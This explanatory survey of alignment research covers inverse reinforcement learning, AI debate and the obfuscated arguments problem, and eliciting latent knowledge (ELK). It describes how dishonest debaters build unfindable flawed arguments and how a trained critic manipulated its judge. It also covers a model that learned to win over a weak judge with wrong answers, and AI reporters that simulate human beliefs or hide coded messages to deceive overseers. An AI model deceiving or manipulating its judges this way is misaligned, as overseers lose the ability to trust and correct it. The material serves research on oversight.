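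They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated people moving through small mazes. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some were overconfident, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned how each kind planned, and the researchers then inferred the rewards from the behaviour. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward a machine could earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. The version given some known rewards averaged 90 percent, and the version that assumed near-optimality averaged 86 percent. When the network instead learned from simulated people who fitted a standard model, the average was 80 percent if that model was Boltzmann rationality and 67 percent if it was perfect optimality.

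The problem the theorem describes also appeared in experiments. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from a near-optimal planner, the score fell to about 3 percent, and the learned rewards were worthless. Yet for people who acted optimally, this version predicted moves in new mazes more accurately than the successful version did, at 72 percent compared with 64.

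However, the neural network was an imprecise planner. For optimal people, the learned planners scored about 87 and 86 percent, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning biases, but their conclusion depends on the kind of people being observed. The exact algorithm scored only 9 percent on people who were otherwise optimal but made random errors, and it averaged 72 percent across all twelve kinds of people, lower than either learned planner.

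### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No behavioural model will describe people perfectly, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Skalse and Alessandro Abate began to study this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and brought their results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the behavioural model is correct, the remaining ambiguity in the inferred reward does no harm as long as the machine uses that reward in the environment where it learned it, but it may do harm in a new environment.

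The consequences of using a wrong model depend on the kind of error. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates several kinds, but not even a slight error in the discount rate, which is how much less the person values each later step.

The kitchen example shows why. An algorithm that assumes a discount rate of 0.99 cannot tell whether the rewards and penalties for visiting the kitchen belong to the person's reward function, because at that rate they cancel. Suppose the person's true rate is 0.98. The penalty of 1,000 for leaving after one step then counts as only 980, so each short visit brings a net gain of 10. If the person's ordinary rewards are around 1, the algorithm may settle on a reward function that, at the true rate, mostly rewards going to the kitchen. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions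 on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, or in the assumed effects of actions on the world, can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can be disastrous, but their proof relies on reward functions that are almost zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice. They cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors and that these errors shrink as the models improve.

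In 2025 Skalse wrote that if errors in the inferred reward were not roughly proportional to errors in the behavioural model, "we should probably give up on IRL". His theorems with Abate seem to show that they are not proportional, at least in the worst case, but he and Abate recommend only that people use IRL cautiously, check the rewards it infers and combine it with other data. Skalse lists Armstrong and Mindermann's paper among work that serves the same aims as his own. Their theorem was probably not his main motive, though, because he says he studies IRL because data is abundant, the problem is difficult and some safety researchers rely on the method.

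Researchers have continued to work on inverse reinforcement learning, mostly by adopting assumptions that exclude the strangest planners. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents that do not discount the future at a constant rate. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a simpler way to calculate rewards, but acknowledges that the result may not be the agent's real reward function if the behavioural model is wrong.

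*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more encouraging. It shows that, with enough data, a reward function learned from a slightly mistaken person can work in new environments about as well as the person does. The result assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann said designers would have to supply this kind of assumption, and it excludes the anti-rational cake eater.

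The theorem did not affect most of this field. Engineers who use IRL to imitate skilled drivers don't need to know what the drivers really want, as long as the car drives well. But it narrowed the more ambitious project of learning human values, because Armstrong and Shah's group stopped looking for a method that needs no assumptions about how people plan.

### Human comparisons and language models

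The theorem came too late to have also led researchers from IRL to RLHF. The work that introduced RLHF from comparisons appeared in June 2017, six months before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. Christiano, who helped develop it, had described the obstacle in 2015, so an informal version of the argument could have influenced him.

The theorem applies equally to RLHF, however. As Skalse explains, RLHF assumes that annotators' choices reflect the underlying reward apart from Boltzmann noise. If annotators reliably chose the answer they liked less, the same comparisons would imply the opposite reward function. People who wanted to avoid the theorem would therefore have had little reason to choose RLHF. A more practical attraction is that people can often judge a performance they could not give themselves, such as a backflip.

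The assumption behind RLHF is still easier to accept than the assumption that everything people do serves their aims. An annotator who compares two answers is trying to communicate which one is better, unlike someone who is just eating cake.

Language models may supply more of the missing assumptions. In 2020 Armstrong hoped that a machine with a modest set of built-in assumptions could learn the rest from published psychology research. Language models now train on that research, and on many stories in which people eat cake and regret it. Asked why a dieter ate a whole cake, a current model is much more likely to suggest temptation than anti-rationality.

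The theorem still applies, because writing "I regret eating that" is also behaviour, and an anti-rational writer might mean the opposite. Developers still have to assume that people mostly mean what they write, but this assumption is far easier to defend than a complete theory of human bias. For everyday cases, it probably provides most of what Armstrong and Mindermann found missing.

It does not settle which judgements a model should follow when people's opinions change with the wording of a question. A model may also be able to describe what people want without pursuing it. In RLHF, a reward model that treats all the annotators' mistakes as random noise will learn the systematic ones as if they were values.

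## Debate between AI systems and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2018 to 2026

RLHF depends on people recognising good answers, which becomes harder as AI systems take on work that people cannot check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to help people judge answers. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question, a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner, and developers train the model to win. Two years later, trials with human debaters revealed a way to defend false answers that the judge could not detect. Researchers still disagree about how much of this problem they have solved.

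### How a weak judge might settle hard questions

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large change to a computer program. The first debater wrote the change, and the second claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes a single step, a call to a library function, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program will run with a different version of the library. The judge can then decide the debate by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

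The proposal came with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*³. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, whereas 2^*n*, which grows exponentially, has 31 digits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

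Repeated halving lets a judge settle a debate about a computation too long to check in full. Suppose the computation takes a million steps and one debater claims that it ends in "yes". That debater writes down the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, and the first debater writes down the memory at the middle of that half. After twenty rounds, one step is left for the judge to check. Doubling the length adds only one round, so the judge can handle exponentially long computations if the memory contents are short enough to read.

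One AI trying to convince a judge would not achieve the same thing as debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, but the known proof requires an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, but the theorem about debate still holds when some steps of the computation consist of asking a person.

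Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano later extended the theorem to NEXP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be too long to write down, and a debater who described it piece by piece could change the account to suit each question. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater. The copy has no record of the debate after it was saved, so its answers have to fit a single account.

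### Trials with human debaters

Barnes and Christiano tested debate at OpenAI with people playing the AI systems. Debaters who knew some physics argued about physics problems before judges who did not. Early judges were often inattentive, so the researchers accepted only people who answered five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. When a debater found a dishonest way to win, the researchers changed the rules.

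Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) lists the problems they fixed. Dishonest debaters dodged questions about the weak parts of their arguments, so the researchers made both sides state separate claims and chose one claim to pursue in each round. Some debaters then stalled by repeatedly returning to the same question. Under the new rules, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next, which was worthwhile only if they expected to expose a mistake.

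Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Barnes gave an example on the alignment podcast AXRP in April 2021. In a problem about a melting iceberg, one debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and an air bubble inside it, and each statement looked reasonable in context. The remedy was cross-examination. Because a human debater can't be copied partway through a debate and questioned later, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.

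Uncertain claims needed a new scoring system. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, the exaggeration looks like the better answer. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic score. Compared with an honest rival, the exaggerator then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, and does worse on average.

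### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that no prime below X divides RSA-2048 and that no prime between X and RSA-2048 does either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which. Anyone who could reliably tell which for every X could find the factors. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest debater's proof contains an error it cannot locate.

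They did not expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about a primality test. They were more worried about ordinary-looking arguments, and gave a recipe for making them. The debater starts with an answer that may be false and picks a subclaim that would help support it. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends both the subclaim and the step from it to the answer, using more subclaims of the same kind.

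Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater wants to prove that a melting iceberg will raise the water level, when in fact it will not. The debater picks a statement that neither side can settle, such as "the 10^100th digit of π is even", and claims first that the digit is even, and second that if it is even, the water will rise. If the digit is even, the second claim is false. If the digit is odd, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. Exactly one claim is therefore false, and nobody knows which. Splitting each claim in the same way gives four claims, one of them false, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds. A real debater would use statements about buoyancy, which look more relevant.

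If a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and the judge checks 10 at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 1 percent. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. If the checks find no flaw, the judge cannot tell this argument from an honest one with 1,000 correct steps, because in both cases one debater says that the argument is sound and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

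Some long arguments are easier to trust because a single mistake does not ruin them. If an argument fails only when at least 200 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 10 random steps will reveal an error in a failed argument about 89 percent of the time.

The obfuscated arguments problem was a counterexample to the existing rules of debate, but it did not prove that better rules were impossible. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best move in a debate may be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people could deliberately create this situation in plain language, apparently for every physics question the team was studying. Barnes told the AXRP podcast that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" this, and had mostly written such arguments and judged them by eye.

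### What remained of the original hope

Barnes and Christiano did not expect real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that capable models could still find the few places that mattered in an enormous argument. They now concluded that if the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. For these problems, a prover called Merlin can write down a complete proof of polynomial length, and a verifier called Arthur can check it in polynomial time using coin tosses, with a small chance of error.

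In practice, both debaters would write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge would check every step. This method could handle an argument of 1,000 steps, which is more than most people would read, but not one of 2^100 steps. It would also miss much of what experts know. A physicist may be 90 percent sure of an answer from long experience but be unable to write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

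Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. The other was to ensure that a model learns trustworthy rules from its data, so that it doesn't have to defend each rule in a debate. They had begun to think about the second, and expected theory or machine learning experiments to help with it more than further trials with people.

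Their idea, later called imitative generalisation, was to have people check what a model learns. Suppose every husky in a set of training photographs is standing on snow. An ordinary network may learn to label any snowy picture a husky. Imitative generalisation instead searches for written instructions that people find plausible and that help them label the training photographs correctly. People would reject "snow means husky" and accept a description of a fluffy, wolf-like dog, which they could then use on new photographs. Barnes acknowledged that no version yet seemed likely to work in practice.

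By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate. She said on the AXRP podcast that changes to the rules had fixed some problems but the remaining ones needed "a completely different approach". Christiano had left OpenAI and was starting what became the Alignment Research Center, which published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) later that year.

This is strong evidence that the problem changed the direction of their research, because they described it in print and then chose a method designed for the kind of knowledge that debate could not draw out. They thought the problem also affected amplification, Christiano's related proposal for training a model to imitate people who delegate subquestions to earlier models, so amplification was not an obvious alternative. Neither of them seems to have blamed obfuscated arguments for Christiano's departure from OpenAI, so this is not evidence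 that the problem led him to leave.

### Writing out the whole argument

Other researchers continued to work on debate. In 2023, Anthropic reported on experiments that followed an agenda it had developed with New York University. Irving returned to the theory with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. Their *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) dropped the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their method, an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem alone would take, and people answer the same number of questions however long the problem is. For example, developers training a model to write legal contracts could show a human rater the same small number of sentences whether the contract was short or long.

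Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. An opponent with similar abilities can check every step and point out a bad one. The drawback, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues later explained, is that a programmer would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The protocol therefore stays close to the limit that Barnes and Christiano had described, but it greatly reduces the human judgement needed.

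### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep debates short, as in the original proposal. In their 2025 protocol, a prover, Alice, answers a question and divides her argument into a few subclaims. An estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim into further subclaims.

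Each round's score depends on the difference between Bob's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference correctly, and loses the same amount if she predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes increase each round, so if Bob maintains a lie for a while, he loses more when Alice finally exposes it than he gained from it.

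Bob can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She does no better by saying it is too high. If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time she says 0.9 is too low.

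But Bob can also lie. If Alice's argument is correct but needs all ten subclaims, Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false and still give each subclaim a probability of 0.9, claiming that one of them must be wrong. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, and he can make the error on each part even smaller in later rounds.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore depends on a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, at least a quarter of those favourable studies must be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

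Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things about a debate with *d* levels of subclaims:

- If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computation can hold her average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly.

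Alice therefore does best by answering truthfully. At worst, an unstable argument makes her lose while defending a true answer. This makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because the second guarantee does not require stability.

Every argument is stable in a weak sense, because ρ never has to exceed the number of subclaims. But when ρ is that large, the reward for honesty is tiny. With ten subclaims at each of five levels and a ρ of 10, developers might need about 10^5 (100,000) debates to get a useful training signal, which is no better than choosing steps at random. If ρ is 4, they need about 4^5 (roughly 1,000).

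The proof has two practical difficulties. Its limit on Bob's extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. It also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs to know the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train one. After the theorem was first published in June 2025, three researchers found an error in the definition of stability, corrected it and joined the paper as authors.

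### How much the new protocol changes

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, a judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. She thought that the new protocol did not solve her original examples and that the paper's title was a little misleading.

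Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, questioned this. He thought most people who knew about the problem should see the result as significant, and asked whether Barnes's real objection was that Bob might be too hard to find in practice. Irving agreed with much of what Barnes had written.

Barnes seems right if the aim is still to learn everything a model knows, because the protocol still cannot handle a proof that fails if any step is wrong. It is better than ignoring all long arguments, since it can accept stable ones without checking them in full. She also acknowledged that her recipe might not work for every false claim, and that her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. A judge would still need a way to tell whether the evidence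 is independent, since three news reports, for example, may all rely on one witness.

Chen and colleagues adopted a similar restriction when they tried to do without the second debater. An impossibility theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that the second debater can't be removed for computations in general. If the result depends on every answer people give, the judge has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that the result stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. If at least 1 percent of the answers must be wrong to change the result, then about 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding an error when the result has been changed, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million.

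The theory of debate has narrowed from covering all problems in PSPACE or NEXP to covering arguments that people can write out in full or that tolerate some errors. Obfuscated arguments were clearly one cause, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol to deal with them.

### Experiments with language models

Most experiments have instead tested whether debate helps a judge at all. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) summarise the mixed results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges. A 2023 study found that debates helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Results in 2024 were good when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and less clear otherwise. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024)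 presented the first evidence that training models to debate makes judges more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied how debate affects the model that gives the answers. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that did not have the correct answers. Without debate, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because developers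 who have no answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in bold type and capital letters that demanded a verdict against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early runs, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The team prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may also rule out some good objections. They can tolerate a dishonest critic to some extent because they discard it after training and keep only the model's first answer.

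Training the critic may not be necessary. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but also selecting the critiques made no clear difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

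These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a single critique of a mathematics solution leaves no room for the long chains of subclaims that Barnes and Christiano studied. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak to detect the problem, and he and Barnes agreed that new trials with people were needed. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a requirement that debate give the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline.

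In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages of text. Training failed, with the estimator's accuracy staying around 60 percent and the prover hardly changing its behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But their models were very small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and often produced subclaims unrelated to the claim they were supposed to support. Such models would probably fail under any protocol of this kind. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the theory.

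Biased judges are a separate danger. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debates gave one side an argument that exploited a known human bias. Judges chose that side in 119 of 188 cases, or 63 percent. Those who based their decisions on inconsistencies in a debater's story chose it in only 2 of 8 cases, an encouraging result but too small a sample to establish much. Of 194 written explanations, 13 mentioned a bias. People may still be better judges than small AI models, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) concludes.

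### Work at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind

In May 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, based one of its alignment agendas on debate. Its plan for a safety case, an organised argument that a system is safe, still lacked a solution to obfuscated arguments. The plan also required good human input and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris of the institute has since found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. Consulting a varied jury may reduce this risk. According to 80,000 Hours, Irving has left the institute and is now chief scientist of Resolution, which he cofounded.

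The Google DeepMind team plans to look for rules that stop critics from manipulating the judge without restricting what they can say. It also wants to move from mathematics to tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring success on those tasks with a more powerful AI judge that is not used in training. That would show whether debate brings a weak judge closer to a strong one, but the strong judge could also have blind spots.

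## Eliciting latent knowledge and its counterexamples, 2021 to 2022

By late 2021 Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if debate and amplification worked as well as anyone could hope. An AI system might still know things that people could not learn from any argument they had time to follow. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on the problem of training such a system to reveal what it knows.

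### The diamond in the vault

The main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. As in Christiano's earlier story about human feedback, it searches for plans whose predicted videos people will rate well. The part of the system that predicts the videos is called the predictor. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

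The search may find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. But the predictor must have represented the trick somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter honestly answered "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

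People can grade the reporter's answers only when they know what happened, so its training has to use simple cases. Two different reporters would do equally well on them. The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's calculations that represent the diamond and puts their content into words. For instance, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. People reach the right conclusions in the simple cases, so the two reporters give identical answers. Their answers differ only for plans that fool people, which are the plans the reporter is needed for.

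If the people marking the answers make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training than the translator, because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues thought trainers could probably control such errors, for example by penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong. They concentrated on the case where every mark is correct and training still does not favour the translator.

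### The builder and the breaker

The report presents research on this problem as a game between a builder and a breaker, a more explicit version of the method Christiano had described earlier that year. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker then describes a case in which the proposal might fail, including how the predictor works, how people reason, and what bad reporter the training could produce. The builder can ask for more detail or argue that the case contradicts itself. If the case survives, the proposal fails, however unlikely the case is.

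The bad reporter's answer has to be unambiguously wrong, such as saying that the diamond is in the room after a thief has swapped it for a fake. Replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years would not count, because people might disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. The breaker must also make it plausible that the model understands the question and knows the correct answer.

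In most of the cases, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows show which variables directly influence others. Real neural networks are messier. Christiano had already answered this objection when he defended his method.

### Better evaluation

The first proposals tried to improve the answers used in training. One person could operate the vault and try to deceive others who watch the video, and the trainers could use the operator's account as the correct answer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. If a reporter imitates the observer, the trainers will mark its answer as wrong.

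The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred. This reporter gets a perfect score in training, but it will miss an attack that depends on an undiscovered fact about transistors.

AI assistants trained through debate or amplification might help people discover such facts. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest and capable. Their counterexample was that training a network to make predictions may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow. Predicting how a protein folds, for example, may take far less computation than explaining why it folds that way. ARC wanted a solution that required only slightly more resources than training the unsafe system, since developers would otherwise be tempted to skip it. Within that limit, the assistants might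 never discover everything the predictor had learned, in which case a reporter that simulated a well-assisted person would still miss some tampering.

Imitative generalisation, the method Barnes and Christiano had turned to after debate, goes further by having people adopt whatever changes to their picture of the world give the best predictions. But the picture that predicts best may not contain diamonds or robbers. Someone with a perfect simulation of the vault's atoms could predict the video without knowing which atoms to call a diamond. Matching the things in an AI's model to the things people care about is called ontology identification, and the report credits MIRI's researchers with studying it much earlier. Christiano came to it because it was the most obvious difficulty left in imitative generalisation. This was the second time in about a year that a counterexample had led him from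 one problem to another.

### Penalties on the reporter

The human simulator can match the translator on all the data in these cases, so ARC doubted that better data alone could separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann had faced a similar difficulty with human behaviour, but people training a reporter can also look inside the network and penalise features of how it works.

A penalty on complexity can favour a translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a description of how people reason, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. For example, the description might take a million numbers and the dictionary ten thousand. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor gets larger and its concepts move further from human ones. Once the dictionary needs ten million numbers, the same penalty favours the simulator.

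Christiano and colleagues worked through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The people in their example see only how many cells are on in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. The predictor tracks individual cells. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, but the simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave. So the translator grows faster than the simulator as the patterns get larger.

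Penalizing computation time might favor a translator over a simulator, because the predictor has already done most of the computation a translator needs, while a simulator has to reason through the video as a person would. The earlier objection still applies if the translator must consult a large share of a predictor with 10 trillion variables. But the breaker must now also assume that no training question requires the simulator to solve a very hard problem. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the previous ones, because someone might find a clever set of questions that slows down the simulator much more than the translator.

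**Dependence on later computation.** Trainers could penalise reporters for using results from late in the predictor's calculations. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. The predicted video comes at the end of the calculations, so a simulator may have to wait until the predictor has worked out, for example, whether the fake screen in front of the camera later tears and reveals the theft.

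In the counterexample, a very competent thief rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter is faster than the translator, but its answer is wrong if the thief takes the diamond.

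**Working with too many predictors.** Trainers could penalise a reporter that works with many different predictors. This would count against a simulator, which works with any predictor that produces a video, more than a translator, which depends on details of one predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers unless they match expected values. This check adds little to the simulator's size if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation based on a few physical laws would.

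Answers that look reasonable one at a time can be suspiciously inconsistent as a group. For example, some plans might repeatedly read one location in the vault's computer memory. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera, but people don't know this. The predictor assigns these plans a 49 percent chance of tampering and a 1 percent chance of a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People think that tampering and a successful defence are equally rare, so a simulated person who sees a safe diamond gives each explanation half the time. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 25 percent of cases, a successful defence in 25 percent, and both together almost never, although they would coincide in about 6 percent of cases if they were unrelated. The translator's answers don't have this inconsistency.

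Trainers could penalise this pattern, but a simulator might learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because checks that only true answers could pass would be enough on their own to discover the truth. For the counterexample to work, cheating would also have to take less computation than translating. They argued that it sometimes would, but called their argument "very far from watertight".

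### The prize contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to propose training methods. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had already published, even if it did not solve the problem. The top prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

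The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded $70,000 after evaluating 30 early proposals, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won a $50,000 prize. The main families of ideas covered about 90 percent of the entries, and ARC had a counterexample to each family. It had already considered most of the approaches.

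The most common winning idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because honest answers should carry more useful information than a simulated person's beliefs. However, the reporter could use its wording as a code. Entrants dealt with simple codes by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The reporter could still exploit any fact that the video doesn't show. For example, if nobody can see whether a cupboard is open, the reporter can use "open" and "closed" to stand for 1 and 0.

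Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might raise a screen showing a false image of the room, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The thief has done almost the same thing as on the ninth, so the translator's answers hardly change, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To use this difference, trainers need a way to tell when two situations are nearly the same. Comparing the predictor's internal states may not work. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state very little but may completely change the situation described, which would make the translator's answers jump too.

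Barnes and Nate Thomas were among those who proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adjusting the reporter a little each time. An honest reporter might then stay honest because a small update would be easier than becoming a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor may acquire a new way of making predictions, such as switching from tracking objects in the Game of Life to tracking cells. The reporter would then need to learn a second translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier.

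Demski's winning proposal was to change the predictor's state until the reporter gave a different answer to one question, then run the rest of the calculation and check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A bad reporter could defeat this test by treating the change as a coded message about which imaginary situation to describe. Like several other counterexamples, this one requires a fairly elaborate reporter, and ARC did not estimate how likely training would be to produce it.

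### Is the worst case the right standard?

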